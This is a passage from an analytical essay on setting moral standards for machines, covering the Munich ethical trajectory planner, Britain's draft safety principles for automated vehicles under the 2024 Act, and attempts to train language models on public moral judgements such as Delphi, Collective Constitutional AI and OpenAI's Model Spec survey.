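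This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured risk with the same model the ethical planner used to minimise it. A planner will usually do well on the quantity it optimises, even if that quantity is a poor estimate of real danger. The harm in simulated crashes is a better test, since it depends on which collisions happened. It mostly agreed with the risk figures, but for pedestrians and cyclists it was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the main claimed benefit remains unproven.

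The simulated road users also followed fixed routes and did not react to the car, whereas a real cyclist might brake or move over. For this reason the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the tests, so the tests could not have exposed the fault in its formula.

TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023) says that the algorithm decides in a fraction of a second and announces road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR. Anyone can repeat the simulations with the public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. Running all of them, ten at a time, takes around 48 hours, or about 14 minutes per scenario. Saving log files takes part of that time, but the research code was probably not ready to drive a car.

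*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises earlier planners for ignoring differences in perspective, and proposes one that can switch between minimising risk for the car and minimising it for any other road user. In the example above, it would choose path 1 from the passenger's perspective and path 2 from the cyclist's. Switching makes the conflict easy to see, but a car on the road still needs a rule for combining the perspectives.

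### Could surveys set the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example. They want the final weights to come from a social consensus among all road users, and propose user studies as the next step. Their 2021 paper also discusses an "ethical knob" that each owner would set between altruist and egoist, paying a higher insurance premium for egoism. The European Union's regulation would rule out the egoist end because it doesn't allow a car to rank people outside it below its passengers.

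Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, asked whether people want cars to minimise the probability of an accident or to balance it against severity. According to Krügel's dissertation, participants in this project and a later one cared about both probability and severity. In the later project, 1,807 people in Germany moved a self-driving car left or right between two other vehicles on a screen. A crash was least likely in the middle position, and any crash would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car toward the vehicle with fewer occupants. Imagining themselves riding in the self-driving car made little difference to how far they moved it.

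*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to eight countries and almost 11,000 people. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. How people balanced probability against severity hardly differed between countries, which agreed much more closely than in the Moral Machine experiment. The gap Bonnefon and colleagues had found between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy also disappeared. That is encouraging, but accepting a slightly higher risk on a screen has no real consequences, and the original gap appeared when people thought about spending money.

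These answers support multiplying probability by harm, or something like it, over counting crashes, but they can't yet determine the weights. In the example with two paths, a person who chooses path 2 might want equal risks, want to protect whoever is worst off, or favour cyclists. If equality is the reason, the choice shows only that this person's w_E is more than a sixth of w_B. A survey could narrow the range with many pairs of paths where the principles favour different choices. It would have to vary harm as well as probability, because every crash in the German task was fatal and the answers therefore can't show how people would weigh a likely broken arm against an unlikely death.

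The surveys do cast doubt on two parts of the planner. German participants gave more room to vehicles with more people in them, but a car usually can't count the people in another vehicle. The formula averages over road users, so a full bus seems to count the same as a car with one driver. Engineers could partly fix this by assuming a typical number of occupants for each type of vehicle.

The second concerns cyclists. The harm estimate already protects them more because the same collision injures them more severely. The responsibility term gives them further protection by holding every motor vehicle partly responsible, even when its driver has done nothing wrong. Krügel and Uhl did not find that people in any of the eight countries wanted to favour cyclists beyond their greater vulnerability. The Munich researchers' moral argument for the extra protection, that cars and trucks bring most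 of the danger to the road, may be a good one. But if the weights are supposed to come from the public, a designer can't assume that the public accepts it.

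## The British standard of the careful and competent driver

The British standard compares a driverless car with a careful and competent human driver. German law instead lists what the car must ignore in a dilemma, and the Munich planner needs a weight for each of its principles.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise vehicles that drive themselves while nobody monitors them. A vehicle must first pass a self-driving test, which requires it to travel "safely", meaning "to an acceptably safe standard", and "legally", meaning with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

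These phrases leave open what is acceptable. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), therefore requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of the principles for judging a vehicle's safety. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human ..." and that British roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must consult representatives of the industry, road users and road safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect.

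Each vehicle also needs an authorised self-driving entity, which Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* describes as the company legally responsible for the driving system and its continuing compliance. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS, 2024) says the company must also collect and share safety data. A person on board who may have to take over is not responsible for how the vehicle drives while the system is on. If nobody needs to be ready to take over, a separate operator handles tasks such as maintenance and breakdowns, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

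### How Britain chose the standard

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend reforms of the law, held three consultations on automated vehicles between 2018 and 2020. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, lists the three standards they proposed:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
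- overall, safer than the average human driver

Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In January 2022 the Commissions left that choice to a politician by recommending that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard.

The government of the day then proposed the first option, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents thought the standard too low, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet it.

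The Automated Vehicles Bill reached Parliament in November 2023. Brian Wong, a lawyer quoted in Van Fleet World's *Self driving vehicles to be on British roads by 2026*, says the main changes during its passage were the comparison with careful and competent drivers and the duty to consult. The government addressed fairness between road users in notes published alongside the Bill. PACTS reports that in these notes it promised a principle to prevent automated vehicles from adversely affecting vulnerable road users. Neither of the two aims in section 2 mentions this, so keeping the promise depended on what ministers later put in the statement.

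### The draft principles

The Department for Transport asked for evidence between June and September 2025. A companion document, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises the 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Safety and road-user groups sent 11, insurers nine, and developers and manufacturers seven. The department counted no disability groups among the respondents. Of the 59 respondents who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Opponents argued that international rules already covered it, or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety.

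In June 2026 the department published a draft statement of ten principles and asked for comments by 9 September. The principles include that self-driving vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards early and behave predictably. Under Principle 6, on fairness, vehicles should try to minimise the risk to people inside and outside them, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, they should show consideration around people at greater risk, including children, older adults and disabled people.

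The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the draft uses "equivalent". The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, that the planned United Nations regulation also uses a competent and careful driver, and that stricter demands would delay the safety benefits. Bonnefon and colleagues made the same kind of argument about delay against a law on dilemmas, and both arguments hold only if the vehicles are much safer than the drivers they replace.

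None of the ten principles is specifically about dilemmas. The closest is Principle 6, under which the vehicle "should seek to minimise the potential for harm" when risks occur. Read literally, this supports hitting one person to spare three, a choice Germany's Ethics Commission could not agree on. The comparison with a human driver doesn't help much here, because a careful driver with half a second to react isn't following a policy that the vehicle could copy.

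In December 2026 the statement is still a draft. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK, a trade body that supports the draft, wrote in October that the department would analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final text. A consultation on the rest of the regime should follow around the turn of the year, and the government expects the whole regime to be in place in the second half of 2027.

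The marketing restrictions will start earlier, on 7 January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). From then, companies may not market a vehicle as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless it has authorisation. Passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis since September 2026, but according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), a safety driver sits behind the wheel.

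### Which drivers are the benchmark?

"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging whether a human driver is driving safely, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out. A court applies it after the event to one person's driving on one occasion, so it does not need to know how often careful and competent drivers crash. An engineer who must make an automated vehicle as safe as those drivers does need that figure.

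In an invented example, human drivers in a country have 100 serious crashes per billion miles. Drunk, distracted and speeding drivers cover 10% of the miles and have 40 of the crashes, so the other drivers have 60 crashes in 900 million miles. An automated car has 50 crashes per billion miles.

| Human drivers used as the benchmark | Serious crashes per billion miles | The automated car has |
|---|---|---|
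| All drivers | 100 | half as many |
| Drivers who are sober, attentive and within the speed limit | 67 | a quarter fewer |
| The safest 5% of drivers | 30 | two-thirds more |

The car passes easily or fails badly depending on which drivers count as "careful". The government says only that the standard is higher than that of the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Principle 10 comes closest to a definition. Under it, any data from human drivers should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", which is the group in the second row. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter benchmark for automated lane-keeping, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

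The public disagrees about this too. Researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Most of the drivers thought most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. One participant in Stirling said the standard was "too vague and subjective to be a reliable benchmark". Support for the standard rose when people understood that it meant better than average.

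### Behaviour or crash statistics?

The department chose to test behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and set no numerical target for crashes. This fits how people in the workshops talked about good driving. Testing behaviour is also practical because a new vehicle hasn't driven far enough for its crash record to be good evidence of its safety.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careful and competent drivers cause one death every 200 million miles and a trial fleet drives 5 million miles a year. Even if the fleet never killed anyone, it would have to drive about 600 million miles, which would take 120 years, to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than those drivers.

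Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. The department cites research by Waymo, which found that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. The department accepts that this record, from one company on American roads, may not apply to other companies or to Britain.

Observed driving is a less reliable guide to a machine's competence than to a person's. An examiner can infer a lot from a short drive, because a person who notices a cyclist at one junction will probably notice one at the next. Software can handle thousands of test scenarios well and still fail in a situation that no human would find difficult. Some respondents to the call for evidence said that automated vehicles vary less than people and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations. The department nevertheless reasons that if each vehicle behaves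 like a careful and competent driver, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as such drivers, though only crash data can confirm this.

The Act requires the transport secretary to assess the fleet's performance and publish a report every year. Respondents proposed many measures for this, including collisions per mile and near misses, although several companies objected that near misses were neither useful nor practical. The draft statement doesn't specify what result would count as failure, so a minister could receive bad figures and still have to decide whether they are bad enough to act on.

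### Fewer deaths overall, more among pedestrians

A standard that judges driving as a whole can hide who is getting hurt. In an invented example, human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region, and two companies each offer a fleet to replace those drivers. Fleet A rarely hits other vehicles but is poor at detecting pedestrians in the dark.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
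|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 35 | 23 |
| Cyclists | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 66 |

Fleet A cuts deaths by 20% while killing 40% more pedestrians. Measured by total deaths, it meets both aims in section 2 if careful and competent drivers would have killed at least 80 people.

Principle 6 is supposed to prevent this, but the word "disproportionate" weakens it. A company could argue that ten more pedestrian deaths are proportionate when 30 vehicle occupants survive. A ban on any increase in risk to any group would be clearer but harsh, because it would reject a fleet that saved 30 occupants but killed one more pedestrian. There is still a good argument for the stricter rule, because occupants benefit from the journey, while the pedestrians who take on the extra risk may get nothing.

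With Fleet B, pedestrian deaths fall slightly, but pedestrians' share of all deaths rises from 25% to 35%. Nobody's risk has gone up, so Principle 6 seems to allow this, even though most of the gain goes to people in vehicles. Fleet B also makes every group safer, as many respondents wanted.

Several respondents also asked for crash data split by type of road user, without which Fleet A's record would look like a success. But splitting the data leaves fewer deaths in each group. The difference between 25 and 35 deaths is about 1.3 times its standard error, so a single year's figures could not show that Fleet A was more dangerous to pedestrians. With ten times as much traffic, 250 deaths against 350 would be clear evidence. The figures also need to account for how much people walk. If walking increased by half, 35 deaths would mean a lower risk per mile walked than 25 did before.

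The problem is avoidable. Waymo claims its cars have 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, and 82% fewer with both cyclists and motorcyclists. But respondents worried about smaller groups within these categories, such as wheelchair users, whom the software may not recognise, and children, who may be too short for sensors to detect. Others cited facial recognition systems that work less well on people who are not white. This is weaker evidence, because a car doesn't need to identify a face to detect a person.

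*Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, by the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne, describes their firm's proposal to replace "seek to minimise" risk with a duty to take active steps to minimise it. They also consider "being considerate around" vulnerable people too weak. Stronger wording might help in a dispute, but a maximum acceptable increase in risk for each group would be more useful, because an inspector could check it.

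### How safe people want the cars to be

Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey that asked 1,000 people in the United Kingdom whether they would use an automated vehicle, depending on how its safety compared with that of a competent and careful human driver.

| Safety of the automated vehicle | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
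| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

The draft standard corresponds to the second row, so a vehicle that only just met it would attract little more than a third of the public. But the percentages are hard to interpret because people have such different drivers in mind. In the workshops, participants often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided any crash the researchers described. Someone who assumes this will take "as safe" to mean almost perfect, whereas someone who considers most drivers careful and competent will take it to mean roughly as safe as the driving they see today.

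People also underestimate how dangerous the roads are. On average, respondents guessed that traffic had killed or seriously injured 11,402 people in the UK in 2023, when the official figure was 29,711. Suraci suggests that correcting this mistake could increase support for automated vehicles. It might, but campaigners should be careful with the claim, which Suraci repeats, that human error causes 88% of crashes. According to the department, human error was a contributory factor in 88% of recorded collisions in 2020. Removing the human driver would not prevent all of those, because many crashes have several causes and software also makes errors.

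People's reluctance to use a vehicle that is only "as safe" does not prove that the legal minimum should be higher. Companies can exceed the minimum, and passengers can refuse to ride until they do. Pedestrians have no such choice, so their protection depends much more on the legal minimum.

A second survey, in February 2025, came closer to asking people as citizens. Support for the widespread introduction of automated vehicles almost doubled when the question specified 10% fewer deaths and serious injuries instead of no change. As Suraci describes it, the question gave only the total. Fleet A would reduce deaths by more than 10%, but more pedestrians would die, and we can't tell from the survey how many supporters would still want the vehicles if they knew that.

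## Language models: moral judgements as training data and as written rules

British ministers can ask the public how safe a car should be, but they write the standard themselves. Some developers of language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, have tried using the public's answers directly to train their models. One method trains the model on people's judgements of particular acts. Another asks people for general principles and trains the model to follow them.

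### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021. A user types in an act and gets a short verdict, for example that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, or that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public demo received over four million queries.

The training data combine existing collections of everyday situations and people's judgements of them. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) count 1.7 million judgements in the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. The researchers used software to create extra judgements from existing ones, so the total is larger than the number of answers people gave. For example, the software turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect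 the feelings of others", and recorded agreement with the first and disagreement with the second.

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) examined where the data came from. Every collection took at least some of its situations from Reddit, and three relied heavily on a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The judges were paid workers on Mechanical Turk. In the collections that recorded their demographics, the workers were overwhelmingly white and American.

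Training adjusts the program to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. If s is a situation, j is the verdict on it, and p(j | s) is the probability that the program gives to that verdict, training minimises

−[log p(j₁ | s₁) + log p(j₂ | s₂) + …]

Talat and colleagues point out that even a perfect result would only reproduce what this group thought at the time. Suppose 70% of the group thought an act was wrong and 30% thought it was fine. A perfect program would assign those probabilities to the two verdicts, but a user shown only the more likely verdict would read "It's wrong" and not learn that 30% disagreed.

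The researchers tested Delphi on 1,000 situations from the same data that they had left out of its training, and crowdworkers accepted 92.8% of its verdicts. The figure was 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from 2020, and 79.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023. The comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on thousands of similar questions. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when the researchers included some examples in its prompt, so much of the gap probably came from its lack of examples of the kind of answer they expected.

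In another test, Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000. Training on the other 99.9% added about six percentage points. The model Delphi was built on had presumably already learned most of these judgements from ordinary text.

### Where Delphi went wrong

Visitors to the demo soon found strange verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* lists Delphi's answers about spending money on Christmas presents for one's children: $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi judged becoming a robot bad but becoming a cyborg acceptable. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers themselves said that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts such as running a red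 light in a hurry.

The program could score 92.8% on its test and still make these mistakes because the test situations resembled its training data, while visitors typed in whatever they thought might make it fail.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi more systematically, combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output disagreed with 1.3% of them, or about 105. The rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2%.

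Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned what people aspire to. It also shows how much a judgement depends on one word. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be a claim about morality or about the law in some country, and a person would ask which was meant.

### Is a predicted verdict a moral instruction?

Talat and colleagues first published their criticism of Delphi as *A Word on Machine Ethics* in November 2021, a month after the system appeared. They argue that such a system is unsafe no matter how accurate it becomes, whereas most critics had complained about particular answers.

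Part of their argument concerns the data. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "It's bad", which is health advice, but the program puts it in the same category as theft. The situations are also only a few words long, and people often need to know more before they can judge.

Talat and colleagues' central objection is that Delphi's makers described it as a model of what people think, but its output is phrased as a judgement of what is right. To describe people's views, Delphi would have to output something like "Most of our labellers would call this rude" instead of "It's rude", which is a moral judgement. Talat and colleagues conclude that any program which generates moral judgements reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend.

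The objection is right about Delphi as released, but the fault lies partly in the output format. A program that printed "about 70% of 500 American crowdworkers would call this wrong" would only report opinion, as a poll does. The objection applies again as soon as anyone acts on the output, as Jiang and colleagues did. In one experiment, they used Delphi to select the most morally positive of several candidate sentences for a story, so its predictions worked as instructions.

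Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgements. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess came very close because the ox had a true weight and the errors cancelled out. Moral judgements have no scale to check them against, and averaging does not cancel out a prejudice that most people share, such as the hostility to Roma people that majorities hold in parts of Europe. People change such views through argument, but a program that gives verdicts without reasons leaves them nothing to argue with, and Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy".

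They suggest instead that engineers build safety into machines, like seat belts in cars, without giving the machines any moral reasoning. This works well for cars, as in nuTonomy's rule about crash energy. It works less well for a chatbot, because users ask it moral questions whether or not its developers want them to, and even a refusal to answer reflects a choice somebody made.

Jiang and colleagues are more modest in the journal version. They describe Delphi as trained to predict the judgements of American participants, and say that they do not necessarily endorse those judgements. They acknowledge that the labellers were mostly educated and white, and write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday ethical decisions. But they defend mixing morality with manners by arguing that psychologists have found no coherent line between the two, an argument that applies to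 rudeness in a library but hardly to soy allergies.

Jiang and colleagues' main answer to the problem of shared prejudice is reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should adjust particular judgements and general principles to each other until they fit. They tried two steps in this direction. For Delphi+, they collected new labels on 78,131 queries from the demo, many about race and gender, and disagreement with the human-rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. For a hybrid version, they added ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It splits a phrase such as "mass genocide for greater good" into parts, judges each part, applies the rules, and searches for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. The hybrid scored 3.7 percentage points higher on hard cases that users had submitted and 2 points lower on ordinary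 ones.

These are real improvements, but the rules never change in response to the judgements. The researchers had also adopted learning from examples partly to reduce the role of their own values, but they brought those values back in by choosing rules to correct the method's faults.

### From public votes to a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a constitution, which is a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A model uses these to compare possible answers to a prompt, and training shifts it toward the answers that better fit the principles. Anybody can read the principles, which makes them easier to dispute than 1.7 million verdicts.

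In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology, asked the public to write a constitution for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting model, which they believe was the first language model trained on principles collected this way.

| Step | Result | Decided by the researchers |
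|---|---|---|
| Recruit a sample | 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region | To leave out people unfamiliar with generative AI |
| Collect statements | 1,127 statements | Which 21 statements to show as examples at the start |
| Screen them | 275 statements | Which ones were duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or unclear |
| Hold the vote | 38,252 votes | That people had to vote 30 times before adding a statement |
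| Select by support | Statements scoring at least 0.723 | How to score support, and to stop at 95 ideas |
| Rewrite | A list of principles | Which statements to merge, and the final wording |
| Train | One model with the public constitution and one with Anthropic's | To use the same training prompts for both |

Participants used Polis, an online platform for large discussions, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. They cast about 38 votes each; the paper gives 34, but that seems to be the average per submitted statement. The researchers excluded people who had not read about or discussed generative AI, because in pilots they gave unusable answers. That is understandable, but the technology will affect them too. The researchers also could not balance the sample by race, because the recruiting company's tools did not allow it.

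The screening removed three-quarters of the statements. Some were nonsense, but it also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. As a result, the researchers never learned whether the public wanted the model to do so.

To choose among the rest, software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement then received a score for group-aware consensus:

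score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

In an invented example, group A contains two-thirds of the participants. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and is included. If everyone in group A and 70% of group B agree with another statement, it scores 1 × 0.70 = 0.70 and is excluded, although 90% of all participants support it. A statement that all of group B rejects scores zero. This scoring protects minorities far more than averaging Moral Machine voters does, since under averaging 30% of people could lose nearly every dispute.

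The score protects a minority only if the software has identified it as a group. If 10% of participants, spread evenly over both groups, reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and is included. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is accurate for people in a minority spread across the groups. The score also lets a group block principles but doesn't help it get its own adopted.

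The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas from the public, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, so that their unchanged training method would be likely to work. The cut-off therefore has no moral significance. The median statement scored 0.70, so many statements probably fell close to the line. Statements received at most about 139 votes each on average, around 49 of them from the smaller group. With that many votes, the score of a statement with 85% support in both groups has a standard error of about 0.05, so chance must have decided whether some ideas became principles.

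The rewriting could also change the meaning. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The new version only compares the available answers instead of setting a standard, so a rude answer can satisfy it if the other is ruder.

### What the public constitution changed

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity and on access for disabled people. Most of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's concentrated on preventing bad behaviour.

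The researchers kept everything else about the training the same, including the random seeds, so the constitution is the most likely cause of any difference between the models.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

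The last two rows are Elo scores, a scale from chess in which a gap of 22 points means that the higher-rated side wins about 53% of comparisons. Raters therefore found the public's model very slightly less harmless. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text treats it as harmlessness.)

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. This fits the public's principle about disabled people, though the experiment can't show which principle caused the improvement.

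More surprisingly, on a test of political opinions, the model trained on Americans' principles matched Americans' views less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because that model more often declined to give an opinion. The two findings are consistent, since people with strong political views may still want a chatbot to stay out of politics. A developer who had trained the model on the public's opinions would have missed that preference.

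Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) still said that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. After writing it, OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the document. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that respondents "largely agree" with the Spec. The company adopted changes based on some of the disagreements.

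LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, puts the agreement at 80% and says OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others, and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also published the survey data, so outsiders can check how closely the changes reflect the answers.

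An 80% agreement rate could mean that each person disagreed with a fifth of what the Spec implies, or that a fifth of the people disagreed with nearly all of it. According to LLMBase, the participants came from more than 50 countries, or about 20 people per country on average. That is enough to detect a rule that people almost everywhere dislike, but far too few to show what people in any one country want.

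Refusing some of the public's requests can be reasonable, because people can ask for something dangerous or something a model cannot do. But OpenAI judged each proposal itself. Huang and colleagues instead applied one formula to every statement that passed their screening, and a formula makes it harder for a company to keep only the answers it likes.

In both exercises, the company kept the final decision. Anthropic trained the model based on the public's input as an experiment and used its own constitution for its commercial models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the Spec guides training, evaluation and governance, and that the company is investing in public feedback such as collective alignment. That feedback is advisory, and whether a sample of 1,000 people would have the authority to do more than advise is a separate question.

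### Language models on Moral Machine dilemmas

Other researchers have asked language models, instead of the public, what they would do in a crash. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) builds on two earlier comparisons, from 2024 and 2025, that gave language models Moral Machine dilemmas as text. The second suggested that larger models answer more like people, but it covered too few models to establish a trend.

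*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* tested whether further training changes such answers. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer-generated solutions to economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and another to balance its payoff against what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

Both versions then endorsed cars that save more lives. The self-interested version's answers became less favourable to buying such a car when family members were on board, as had those of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents. The other version's answers did not depend on who the passengers were. The original GPT-4o consistently gave answers that put others ahead of itself.

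A language model has no family and does not buy cars, so its "willingness to buy" is only text. The useful finding is that a small set of examples about games changed its answers about deaths on the road. The researchers chose the payoffs in those games without drawing on public judgements.

Takemoto's 2026 study covered 75 versions of language models, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most of them answered 10,000 dilemmas. From the answers, Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs for each model, one for each Moral Machine attribute, and measured how far they were from the human ones:

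D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the model's AMCE and h the human one. Identical AMCEs give a distance of zero.

Larger models were closer to people. The distance was proportional to size^(−0.10), so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained only half of the variation, however, and the sizes of the commercial models were estimates. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among small models.

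Takemoto calls this an improvement in "moral judgment capabilities" and suggests that larger models would be more reliable where ethical failures are serious. The distance measure cannot support that. In an invented example with two attributes, the human AMCEs for sparing the young and for sparing the larger group are both 0.5.

| Model's behaviour | AMCE, age | AMCE, number | Distance from humans |
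|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin every time | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Always spares the young and the larger group | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Ignores age and always spares the larger group | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Slightly favours the old and usually spares the larger group | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The second model always chooses what most people prefer, yet it scores no closer to them than a coin flip. The last model reverses the public's preference on age and scores closest. A human average of 0.5 reflects disagreement among people, and a single model can match it only by sparing the young in some age dilemmas and the old in others. Dickerson and colleagues found that language models' answers to questions about kidneys vary much less than people's, and this measure counts such consistency as an error.

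Even a perfect match would not show that a model was right. The human figures come from volunteers who could not ask for equal treatment, and Takemoto notes that most of them lived in Western countries. German law forbids a driverless car to weigh people by age. A model that obeyed this ban would have an AMCE of zero for age, so obeying the law would count against it, placing it at least 0.49 away from the human average regardless of its results on the other eight attributes.

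The larger models may also have been trained on more text about the Moral Machine. Takemoto argues that they can't have memorised the answers, because the dilemmas combine the attributes in so many ways. But a model could match people's answers by learning only the general findings, such as that people spare the young, and newspapers reported those around the world. Researchers could check this by asking people and models about attributes that the Moral Machine never tested.

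### A principle is not yet a specification

The rule "Choose the response that is most respectful" does not give engineers a way to tell whether a system has followed it, as a specification should. The model has to interpret "respectful", and two people reading the same answer may disagree about whether it qualifies.

The public's model, whose constitution asked for objectivity, shows the difficulty. It explained at length why the moon landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. But it declined political questions more often than the other model did. Huang and colleagues attribute both behaviours to the principle of objectivity, because the moon landing is a matter of evidence and politics is more subjective. This explanation is plausible, but they gave it after seeing the results. If answering more and answering less can both count as following the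 principle, no result could have shown that the model failed to follow it. A test would require specifying beforehand which questions the model should answer.

The researchers also showed the models some of the public's principles. Answers from the public's model tended to agree with them, while those from the other model tended to object. These answers are weak evidence of how the models behave, since a model can produce an answer that endorses accuracy and then one that contains an invented fact.

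Principles can also conflict. For example, the friendliest answer to a bad business plan may not be the most honest one. nuTonomy's engineers ranked their rules to resolve such conflicts. Huang and colleagues had the public vote on each statement separately and left the trade-offs to the model, so another model trained on the same text could resolve them differently.

A developer can turn a principle into a testable specification. For example, the public voted for answers that are clear and concise. The specification might require that, on 500 set questions, at least 90% of answers stay under 150 words and at least 80% of test readers can then correctly answer a question about the content. These thresholds measure only part of what people voted for, and a model could meet them with short, clear answers that leave out an important warning.

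Testing has limits even when the rule is exact. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better on a set of test prompts than its best system from May 2024, but still had "significant room for growth". If a model responds to 500 such prompts without harassing a user, its true failure rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. At a rate just under that, a service with a million conversations a day would produce almost 6,000 failures daily. This calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble what users type.

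## Whose judgements should count, and when they may bind

OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about its rules for language models and then decided for itself which of their views to adopt. The Moral Machine collected answers from millions of people, and no government has to act on any of them. The argument for giving such answers more influence has three premises and a conclusion:

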